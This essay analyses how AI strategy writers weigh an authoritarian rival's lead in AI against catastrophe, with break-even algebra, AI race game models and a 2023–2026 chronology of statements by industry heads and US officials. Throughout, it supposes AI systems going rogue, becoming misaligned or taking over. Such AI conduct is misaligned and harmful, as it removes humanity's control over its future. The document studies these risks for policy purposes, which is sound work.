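# Claims in AI strategy writing that an authoritarian victory would be worse than catastrophe

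## Two feared outcomes and the ways of ranking them

Since 2023, heads of AI companies, national-security writers and US officials have argued that an authoritarian rival, nearly always China, must not win at advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the same people believe that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Fear of the rival tends to favor building AI quickly, while fear of the technology tends to favor building it slowly, or at least pausing for safety checks. Anyone who holds both fears has to weigh them against each other, but few writers on the subject do so openly.

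### What the United States and China are competing over

In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, described the technology as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It compared the technology's arrival to a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing in the world, and expected this possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the theme in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor, he thought such AI could be two years away and would be "better than humans at essentially everything". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, calls it "superintelligence". In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than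 the smartest human, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI progress had sped up sharply since roughly the summer of 2026. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

A technology like that promises both wealth and weapons, so neither government wants the other to have it first. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that if the two countries stay neck and neck, it will be rational for both to keep pushing unless somebody produces very strong evidence of danger. The United States is slightly ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts the gap at several months or more and names China as the only other country with well-resourced labs chasing the frontier. *Amodei Declares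 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate from November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Washington tries to maintain the lead mainly by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate that December, called access to those chips and the tools that make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

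In his January essay, Amodei raises both fears, that AI might "go rogue and overpower humanity" and that it might help authoritarians build "a global totalitarian dictatorship" (quoted in The Irish Times, 2026). Catastrophe, in the strict sense, means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI. Authoritarian victory means that a rival authoritarian state uses advanced AI to gain lasting dominance over other states.

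Writers do not always keep to those meanings. When Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could cause "catastrophic damage", his example was a network of hijacked computers that takes over the internet and costs hundreds of billions of dollars. This is far short of extinction, though he expected the scale of damage to grow from there. Aschenbrenner worries about AI that nobody can control, but he thinks the greatest existential risk comes from new means of mass death. In his view, humanity could destroy itself in a war even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

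The two outcomes can also occur together, since a Chinese project might lose control of its own AI. Amodei makes this point in a passage of his September essay, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in a critical reply, *The Race to What?*. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" because Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and because even if they avoided that, they could dominate democracies militarily. Some of the danger he sees in a Chinese lead is therefore the danger of catastrophe. Calling a rival's lead terrible for that reason does not establish how bad an authoritarian victory would be if the AI stayed under control.

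### A lead, a decisive advantage and lock-in

"Whoever wins AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). People use "wins" to mean three different things.

A country has a lead when its AI is more capable than its rival's for some time. The United States has one now. A lead does not necessarily bring dominance, and the rival's next release can end it. Bauschard asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He also asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and how long it will last.

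A decisive advantage is a margin large enough to overpower other states, including nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner's model is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks; Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, and that a few months might be enough in a very rapid takeoff. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not save the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every warhead that got through. The Gulf War supports the claim that a generation of technology can decide a war, but it gives no evidence that a year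 of AI progress would amount to a generation of weapons, or that a nuclear state would do nothing while its rival built them.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, that can no longer be reversed. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that a robotic police and army, obedient to a single leader, would end that dependence. AI systems with near-perfect lie detection would look for disloyalty in every citizen, and coups and popular uprisings would no longer threaten the regime. Anthropic also expects AI to reduce a regime's need for human enforcers, but does not claim that the resulting rule would last forever.

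A state can have any one of these without the others. A government with second-rate AI might still automate its police and entrench itself at home. To entrench itself worldwide, it would need a decisive advantage, the will to use it, and a way to keep its rule from decaying. Aschenbrenner grants that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, though he would not count on it. He also expects that anyone with such power, not only the CCP, would find it hard to resist using it.

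Anthropic's vocabulary shows how easily the three can be confused. The company wants democracies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but even a 24-month lead is temporary and has to be defended, which makes it very different from a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Elsewhere in the same paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the company expects a contest with no end. Its warnings are therefore best read as warnings about a Chinese lead, and how often a lead would turn into anything worse is a separate question.

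### Five strengths of claim

Writers differ in what kind of victory by a rival they have in mind and in how bad they think it would be. Their claims about how bad it would be come in five strengths.

1. Bad: the world would go better if the rival did not win. Someone can believe this and still think that slowing down is worth the risk.
2. One grave risk among several: the rival's victory belongs on a short list with such things as loss of control and engineered pandemics. The list has no order.
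3. Unacceptable: governments and companies must not let it happen.
4. As bad as catastrophe: there is nothing to choose between permanent rule by the rival and the end of humanity or of human control.
5. Worse than catastrophe: if those were the only two possibilities, catastrophe would be the one to pick.

The differences are easier to see on a numerical scale where catastrophe is 0 and success is 1. Success means that advanced AI arrives, people keep control of it, and no authoritarian state dominates the rest. Calling authoritarian victory "bad" places it somewhere below 1, calling it "as bad as catastrophe" places it at 0, and calling it "worse than catastrophe" places it below 0. Someone who places it at 0.5 is indifferent between certain authoritarian victory and an even chance of success or catastrophe. Calling it "one grave risk among several" suggests a value well below 1 but does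 not specify one, since a risk can be grave because it is likely or because it is terrible.

Calling an outcome "unacceptable" means that it must be prevented, but doesn't rank it against other outcomes. People can use the word for outcomes they value very differently, and most would use it for both catastrophe and authoritarian victory. The difficulty starts when preventing one makes the other more likely. Airlines face this problem on a smaller scale with reinforced cockpit doors, which keep hijackers out but can also keep the captain out while a co-pilot flies the aircraft into a mountain. Calling both events unacceptable doesn't help an airline decide about the door. It has to know how likely each event is and how much worse one would be than the other.

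Suppose one official rates authoritarian victory at 0.7 and another rates it at minus 0.5. Both can truthfully call it unacceptable, and they will vote the same way while racing looks safe. They will disagree only when racing begins to look dangerous, because the official at 0.7 will stop supporting it much sooner.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which has the form of an "unacceptable" claim. In the same sentence he adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he seems willing to drop the prohibition given strong enough evidence of danger, at least in his own company's conduct. That is some reason to doubt that he considers authoritarian victory worse than catastrophe, but only some, because one company can stop while its American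 competitors continue, and he does not say in that sentence what he would want the whole country to do.

### Three phrases and what they leave undecided

Aschenbrenner ends his case against the CCP by writing that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". He does not say how large the risk is, and just before this he allows that the CCP might leave other countries alone. "It all" could mean freedom and democracy, whose survival he says is at stake, or the survival of humanity, since the same chapter discusses self-destruction at length. If he means freedom and democracy, authoritarian victory is a very great loss, but one that leaves people alive. If he means humanity's survival, the loss includes catastrophe, so the phrase cannot be used to compare victory with catastrophe. His policy gives a little more indication of how he ranks the two. He would tolerate some increase in China's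 chances, since he would accept a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the most dangerous period to get more assurance of safety, and he wants the United States to have a large lead partly so that it can use some of it for such a delay.

Anthropic is more guarded. It writes that the prospect of the CCP leading in AI is "among the greatest threats to a ..." to transformative AI. This closely matches the "one grave risk among several" kind of claim. It leaves the other great threats unnamed and unranked, and "threat", like "risk", mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. The phrase is also about the CCP *leading*, which might last only a year. An unsuccessful transition could mean anything from a more repressive world to human extinction.

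Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has described defeat in the most dramatic words of the three, with the phrase "no day after tomorrow". The natural reading is figurative, that defeat would be permanent because there would be no second chance. A literal reading, which hardly anyone would adopt, would equate defeat with extinction. Permanence would make any bad outcome worse, but the phrase doesn't specify which outcome would be permanent. It could be second place in world politics or subjection to a surveillance state, which are very different fates even if both are irreversible.

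Bessent came closer to a ranking in a speech in New York on 23 June 2026, when he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI. The remark gave Seth (2026) the headline *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A fuller Chinese account, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), reports that he placed that risk above worries about safety and unemployment. But the size of a risk depends on how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be, so the remark doesn't show which outcome he thinks is worse. Someone might give a Chinese lead a 30 per cent chance and catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, and think catastrophe ten times as bad. If a Chinese lead counts as a loss of 1, its expected loss is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, and that of catastrophe is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. This person could honestly call a Chinese lead the biggest risk while believing that catastrophe would be far worse. Bessent's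 remark is equally consistent with that position and with the view that defeat would be worse than extinction.

### Stated, required and attributed rankings

An author *states* a ranking by explicitly comparing the two outcomes, for example by writing that permanent totalitarian rule would be worse than human extinction. None of the three phrases contains such a comparison.

A policy *requires* a ranking when it makes sense only for someone who values the outcomes in a certain way. The ranking it requires depends heavily on the probabilities its author believes in. Trump is the clearest example. He rejected calls for a slowdown because he wanted to keep the American lead, and he said the people making them were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had dismissed fears of extinction outright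 a few days earlier. If racing adds nothing to the chance of catastrophe, a mild dislike of Chinese leadership is enough to justify it. Someone who thought racing added ten percentage points to the chance of extinction would need a far darker view of Chinese rule to justify the same policy, or great confidence that racing would prevent that rule. An author who thinks a large lead reduces the chance of catastrophe, as Aschenbrenner does, may see no conflict between preventing catastrophe and preventing an authoritarian victory, and so need no ranking.

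Critics may misstate the rankings and premises they attribute to others. Bauschard says Amodei assumes, whenever he discusses China, that advanced AI will remain an obedient tool of nation-states. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei worries first about misalignment in Chinese projects and only then about what China could do with obedient AI, so the charge fits the second half of the passage better than the first. Bauschard also complains that Amodei asserts the step from a lead to military domination more than he demonstrates it, and that complaint does not depend on this reading.

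If a person's policy requires a certain ranking, that is also weaker evidence than it seems that she believes the ranking. People support policies without working out what the policies commit them to, and someone who did work it out might change her policy instead of accepting the ranking.

### The argument from 2023 to late 2026

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early, blunt version of the claim in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He named Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk and urged the West to build and adopt AI as fast as it could. Amodei now writes that the pause others were asking for that year made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. His own *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in AI and then bargain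 from strength.

By 2026 many of the people building AI wanted to slow down. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to create the means to pace development, as Stanciuc reports. On 12 September Amodei called for pacing, which meant developing the most advanced AI at less than full speed, without stopping. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists Google leaders among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's proposal kept the rivalry with China in place, and he asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, as Stan (2026) describes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

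Trump turned the idea down the next day. On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, yet by 2 October The Star had published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 10 November, however, Bessent promised a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", including exchanges on how to test models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*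 (2026). In his second pacing essay, which Lotz (2026) dates to 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Their disagreement over speed could come entirely from different estimates of how dangerous AI is, even if they agree on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

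| Date | Author and text | Role | Outcome feared | Policy urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen, *Why AI Will Save the World* | Venture capitalist | Chinese dominance in AI | Build and adopt AI at full speed |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Former OpenAI researcher | Authoritarian conquest and lock-in; self-destruction in a tight race | A US-led lead, secure labs, part of the lead spent on safety |
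| Oct 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Head of Anthropic | Authoritarian states gaining the upper hand | Entente of democracies |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic, Paris summit statement | AI developer | Democracies losing the lead; AI risks; economic upheaval | Faster action on all three |
| Dec 2025 | Chhabra, Senate testimony | Witness for Anthropic | China closing the gap | Controls on chips and chipmaking tools |
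| Jan 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Head of Anthropic | AI seizing power; global dictatorship; bioweapons | Chip controls, safety research, transparency rules |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | AI developer | CCP at or near the frontier | Tighter chip controls, a lead of 12–24 months |
| June 2026 | Bessent, New York speech | US Treasury secretary | China getting ahead | Keep the US lead |
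| 12 Sept 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Head of Anthropic | Loss of control; a Chinese lead | Pacing, outside evaluators, chip denial |
| 13 Sept 2026 | Trump, remarks in Ireland | US president | Losing the lead to China | No slowdown |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Bessent, New York speech | US Treasury secretary | Shared AI risks; misunderstanding with China | Compete, with a dialogue and an alert channel |
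| 30 Nov 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Head of Anthropic | Loss of control; authoritarian states building AI first | Slow down without pausing; legislation |

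## How to work out the judgments that a race policy implies

If we know which policy someone supports and the probabilities she believes in, we can use simple algebra to work out how bad she must think a rival's victory would be.

### The break-even value

On the scale already introduced, success is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0, and authoritarian victory is worth v, which can be negative. The three outcomes must not overlap, so if a Chinese project loses control of its AI, that counts as a catastrophe, even if China was ahead at the time.

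Every policy carries some probability c of catastrophe and some probability r of authoritarian victory. Success gets what is left, 1 − c − r. The policy's expected value is the average of the three values, each weighted by its probability:

(1 − c − r) × 1 + c × 0 + r × v = 1 − c − r(1 − v)

A policy's score is therefore 1 minus a deduction for each danger. The deduction for catastrophe is its full probability, because catastrophe destroys everything success would have brought. The deduction for authoritarian victory is its probability multiplied by 1 − v, the difference in value between success and the rival's victory.

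Racing beats a slower option when it loses fewer points in total. Putting the catastrophe terms on one side and the victory terms on the other gives the condition:

added catastrophe risk < averted victory risk × (1 − v)

Added catastrophe risk is the number of percentage points by which racing raises the probability of catastrophe, compared with the slower option. Averted victory risk is the number of points by which it lowers the probability of authoritarian victory. If racing averts any victory risk at all, dividing by that amount gives:

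v < 1 − (added catastrophe risk ÷ averted victory risk)

The right-hand side is the break-even value, at which racing and the slower option are equally good. Suppose the slower option carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of authoritarian victory, while racing carries 15 per cent and 10 per cent. Racing then adds 5 points of catastrophe risk and removes 20 points of authoritarian risk, so the break-even value is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Racing is better for someone who puts v at 0.5 (0.80 against 0.75 for the slower option) but worse for someone who puts v at 0.9 (0.84 against 0.87). Only the changes in the two risks matter, so the break-even value would be the same if racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 55 per cent.

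The break-even value falls below zero only when racing increases the risk of catastrophe by more than it reduces the risk of a rival's victory. In that case, supporting racing requires the view that a rival's victory would be worse than catastrophe. In every other case, a person can support racing while thinking that catastrophe would be worse, perhaps much worse.

A break-even value is an upper limit on v, not an estimate of what anyone believes. A supporter of racing whose probabilities give a break-even value of 0.75 might put v at 0.7 or at −10. The calculation also assumes that she weighs outcomes by their probability, so it doesn't apply to someone who follows an absolute rule against letting a rival win.

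### Four illustrative cases

The numbers below are invented to show how the result moves.

| Catastrophe risk added by racing | Victory risk averted by racing | Break-even value | What a supporter of racing must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 points | 0.75 | Certain authoritarian victory is worse than a 75% chance of success with a 25% chance of catastrophe |
| 15 points | 15 points | 0 | Authoritarian victory is at least as bad as catastrophe |
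| 20 points | 5 points | −3 | Certain catastrophe is no worse than a 75% chance of success with a 25% chance of authoritarian victory |
| Any amount | None | None | No value of v below 1 is enough |

Many people who fear dictatorship would accept the first belief. The third is extreme, because it means preferring the certain end of humanity, or of human control, to a gamble with a 25% chance of authoritarian victory and a 75% chance of success.

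The last row describes a race in which the rival speeds up too. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, explains how this could happen. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and American companies are far from able to keep a determined state out of their systems. If American companies race to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. The group thinks that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI. In that case, racing would increase both victory risk and catastrophe risk, and only someone who preferred the rival's victory to success could favor it.

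Racing could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If it brings a large American lead that makes catastrophe less likely, as Aschenbrenner believes, then the added catastrophe risk is negative and the break-even value rises above 1.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

So far the two probabilities have been fixed numbers. In a real race they depend partly on how much the competitors fear one another's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that effect.

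Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by choosing less safety.

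In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its competitors. That value is v above, so enmity equals 1 − v. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The condition for racing can be rewritten as added catastrophe risk < averted victory risk × enmity, and the third case in the table would need an enmity above 4 to meet it. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to the other side's triumph, but put them "beyond the scope of the current paper". Their model therefore doesn't cover the claim that a competitor's victory would be worse than a disaster.

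The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The reasoning is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful competitor is worth s(1 − e), so the higher chance of winning adds ε × se/μ to its expected payoff. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. As long as the teams are taking some risk, doubling either the enmity e or the number of teams halves their safety.

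The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
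| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases risk. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Surprisingly, risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so it takes large risks when its lead is narrow. Depending on the circumstances, this can be more or less safe than each team knowing only its own capability, and low enmity is one case where it can be safer.

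This risk makes the teams worse off by their own values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when everyone knows everything. For two teams with enmity and μ both equal to 1, the payoff is about 0.17. If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some laboratory evidence about how people behave in such contests. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, under three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. But they bore the risk of their own choices, whereas a catastrophe would affect everyone. Governments also have more advisers and time than laboratory volunteers.

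If the model is even roughly right, v affects the risks themselves as well as how someone should respond to them. A government that comes to believe defeat would be as bad as extinction will cut more corners, and so will its rival if it reaches the same belief. A speech meant to strengthen resolve in Washington could raise the probability of catastrophe if Beijing takes it as a description of what America would do after winning.

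### Estimates for ceding the race to China

Some writers have estimated these values and probabilities. One contributor to an online forum ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results, to compare the United States racing China with the United States not competing at all. The contributor valued extinction at 0 and success by an international consortium at 1. On this scale, an American win in a race was worth 0.95 on average and a Chinese win 0.80, or 0.85 if China had no American rival to rush it. The contributor put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent if the United States won the race, 20 per cent if China won it, and 15 per cent if China built the technology alone.

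Racing scored slightly higher than ceding, at 0.754 against 0.722. The averages imply that the United States won about 53 per cent of the simulated races. The risk of extinction was 10 per cent if the United States won the race and 20 per cent if China did, so the overall risk from racing was 0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 20, or 14.7 per cent. Ceding to an unhurried China carried almost the same risk, 15 per cent, so racing added no catastrophe risk in this simulation. A slight preference for an American-led future was therefore enough to favour racing.

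The contributor had picked those probabilities to suit a typical reader, but later in the discussion gave a personal estimate of about 60 per cent for AI doom, mostly from scenarios with a race, and 45 per cent if there was no race. If the second figure applies to ceding, racing adds at least 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Ceding leaves at most a 55 per cent chance of Chinese victory, since the other 45 per cent is catastrophe, so racing can reduce the chance of Chinese victory by at most 55 points. The break-even value of a Chinese-led future is therefore at most 1 − 15/55 = 0.73. In the simulation, such a future has a higher value than that, so the contributor's own probabilities reverse the conclusion.

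Another forum user objected that using numbers was futile with so many arbitrary inputs, and that simply ranking the outcomes would do as well. The contributor replied that nobody can decide what to do from a ranking without probabilities. The difference between 0.754 and 0.722 deserves little trust, but writing the inputs down showed which one the result depended on.

The AI Futures Project gives a much larger figure for added catastrophe risk. In a worked example that it describes as highly uncertain, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The chance falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, with the United States still ahead of China. Racing therefore adds 35 points. If the slower course raised the risk of Chinese victory by 10 points, the break-even value would be −2.5. Even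 if slowing down guaranteed a Chinese victory whenever humans kept control, and racing removed that risk entirely, the break-even value would rise only to 1 − 35/60, or 0.42. Someone who accepts the 75 and 40 per cent figures and rates authoritarian victory at 0.5 should therefore oppose full-speed racing no matter how much it helps against China.

For many policies, the doubtful number is how much they reduce the risk of an authoritarian victory. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety rules would reduce that advantage by only 1 to 2 per cent. Rejecting such rules would therefore hardly change who wins. If rejecting them lowered the risk of an authoritarian victory by half a percentage point and raised the risk of catastrophe by one point, the break-even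 value would be −1, even though both changes look small.

Estimates of v can be wrong because of double counting. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, another forum post, considers human flourishing under Chinese leadership along with the risks of misalignment and war. All three matter to the choice, but only human flourishing belongs in v, since misalignment in a Chinese project already counts towards c.

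### Adding a third option

Comparing racing only with ceding leaves out the option most advocates of a pause want, which is for both sides to slow down. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, illustrate its importance with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent starts ten miles from it. Two runners side by side at the starting line would do better to cancel the race, if they can.

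A verified agreement would change the break-even value in the example where racing adds 5 points to the chance of catastrophe and takes 20 points off the chance of authoritarian victory. If the agreement carries a 5 per cent chance of each outcome, racing is worse on both counts, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of authoritarian victory, so no value of v below 1 could justify it. But the agreement might fail. If failure leaves the United States where the slower option would have left it, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of authoritarian victory, then an attempt with a one-in-five chance of success lowers the break-even value from 0.75 to 0.6. With even odds of success, the break-even value is 0, and racing is justified only if authoritarian victory is at least as bad as catastrophe.

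The forum simulation gave a similar result. Seeking an international consortium scored 0.748 with a 10 per cent chance of success, just below racing, and 0.774 with a 20 per cent chance. The two options score equally at about 12 per cent. That calculation assumes that the United States cedes the race if talks fail, but a government could negotiate while competing, or speed up again if the talks collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which leaves some time to try negotiating. It also warns that an agreement that breaks down late could be dangerous, because large stocks of chips left idle under it could produce a very fast and dangerous burst of progress once it ended.

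Whether a country should slow down depends heavily on what its rival does, and a newer model makes it possible to say by how much. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can each race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and a winner that paused has none. Pausing makes a state slower but doesn't remove it from the contest, so one side still wins in the end. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results:

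| Choice compared | Catastrophe risk added | Victory risk averted | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or pause, if the rival pauses | 12 points | 32 points | 0.61 |
| Race or pause, if the rival races | 3 points | 27 points | 0.90 |
| Both race or both pause | 15 points | 7.5 points | −1 |

If the rival is racing anyway, joining in adds only 3 points of catastrophe risk, because the rival was likely to win and run the danger itself. This is the model's strongest argument for racing, and it works for anyone who values a rival's victory at less than 0.90. If both states race instead of pausing, their efforts cancel and each is still as likely to win as the other. The rival's chance of victory falls by 7.5 points only because catastrophe happens in those cases instead. To prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, a state must value its rival's victory below −1.

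States that put v between 0.61 and 0.90 are in what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, where each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Below 0.61 they are in Preemption, where each races whatever the other does, even though both would be better off pausing together if v is above −1. Above 0.90 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause regardless. If one state is well ahead, Subversion is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Better verification helps most in the Trust world, because the obstacle there is doubt about the other side. In Preemption, an agreement also needs penalties that make cheating unattractive.

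Like the older model, this one cannot represent the strongest claim, that an authoritarian victory would be worse than catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, and loss of control is worth −C, where C has no upper limit. On the scale used here, v can therefore approach 1 but never fall below 0. The purpose of C is to allow catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. The paper also lists limits that affect the results, including that states move only once and that the contest ends when one of them succeeds.

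Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar difference between AI companies acting alone and acting together. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project's example as an input. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. If a single lab adopts the slower pace, its competitors slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The safety standards that Trump and the companies agreed in September 2026 do not slow the race in the model, because they leave each company free to choose its speed. The percentages are illustrative and rest on assumed inputs, and a foreign rival outside the common rule would weaken it. They still show how much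 "the slower option" can vary. An author who rejects pacing because one company's restraint would achieve little has not yet given a reason to reject a rule that covers every company.

### Outcomes that the three-way division leaves out

War between the United States and China is the most serious omission. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat it as a separate danger of racing, alongside being overtaken and losing control. A race could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt governments to automate parts of their nuclear forces. It could also lead a state that is falling behind to attack while it still can, particularly if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence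 as science fiction, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

War can go into the formula as a fourth outcome with its own value. If racing adds 10 points of war risk, and a war is worth 0.4, the loss is 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 points. With the 5 points of catastrophe risk from the first case, the total loss is 11 points, and the break-even value falls from 0.75 to 1 − 11/20 = 0.45. A war that ended in human extinction would count as catastrophe instead.

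A race can also end without a decisive winner. Mateusz, writing for the research organization Convergence Analysis, describes a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy conflicts and neither side daring to strike first. In another scenario, the United States becomes much stronger than China but still has to bargain. Whether such worlds count as success depends on how well people live in them, and many would fall between success and authoritarian victory. Mateusz also notes that racing may leave the United States in a better position than China but a worse one than some other strategy would have. The inequality tests only the second comparison.

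China might pull ahead and then lose its advantage after a few years, which could do serious harm without amounting to lasting rule. Suppose that half of the 20 points of victory risk in the first case were of this kind and did little harm in the long run. Racing would then reduce the risk of lasting authoritarian victory by only 10 points, and the break-even value would drop to about 0.5. Counting every Chinese lead as a permanent victory therefore makes racing look better than it is.

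Success may also be worth less after a race, because the race might concentrate power in the hands of the American officials and executives who win it, a danger Mateusz lists. If success after a race is worth 0.95 instead of 1, and racing succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the loss is 3.75 points, nearly as much as the 5 points of added catastrophe risk. The break-even value in the first case would then be 0.56.

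## The case for a coalition of democracies

Amodei and Anthropic have developed the fullest version of the argument that democracies should lead in AI and then bargain with China from strength. They have never set it out as a list, but their essays since 2024 rely on six premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive within a few years, and more than one country can build it.
2. A country that gets it well before the others could dominate them by force.
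3. An authoritarian government is more likely than a democracy to use it that way, or to make its own rule permanent.
4. Democracies can get well ahead and stay there, mainly by keeping advanced chips from China.
5. They can do this without losing control of what they build.
6. A China that is far behind will accept terms that an equal China would refuse.

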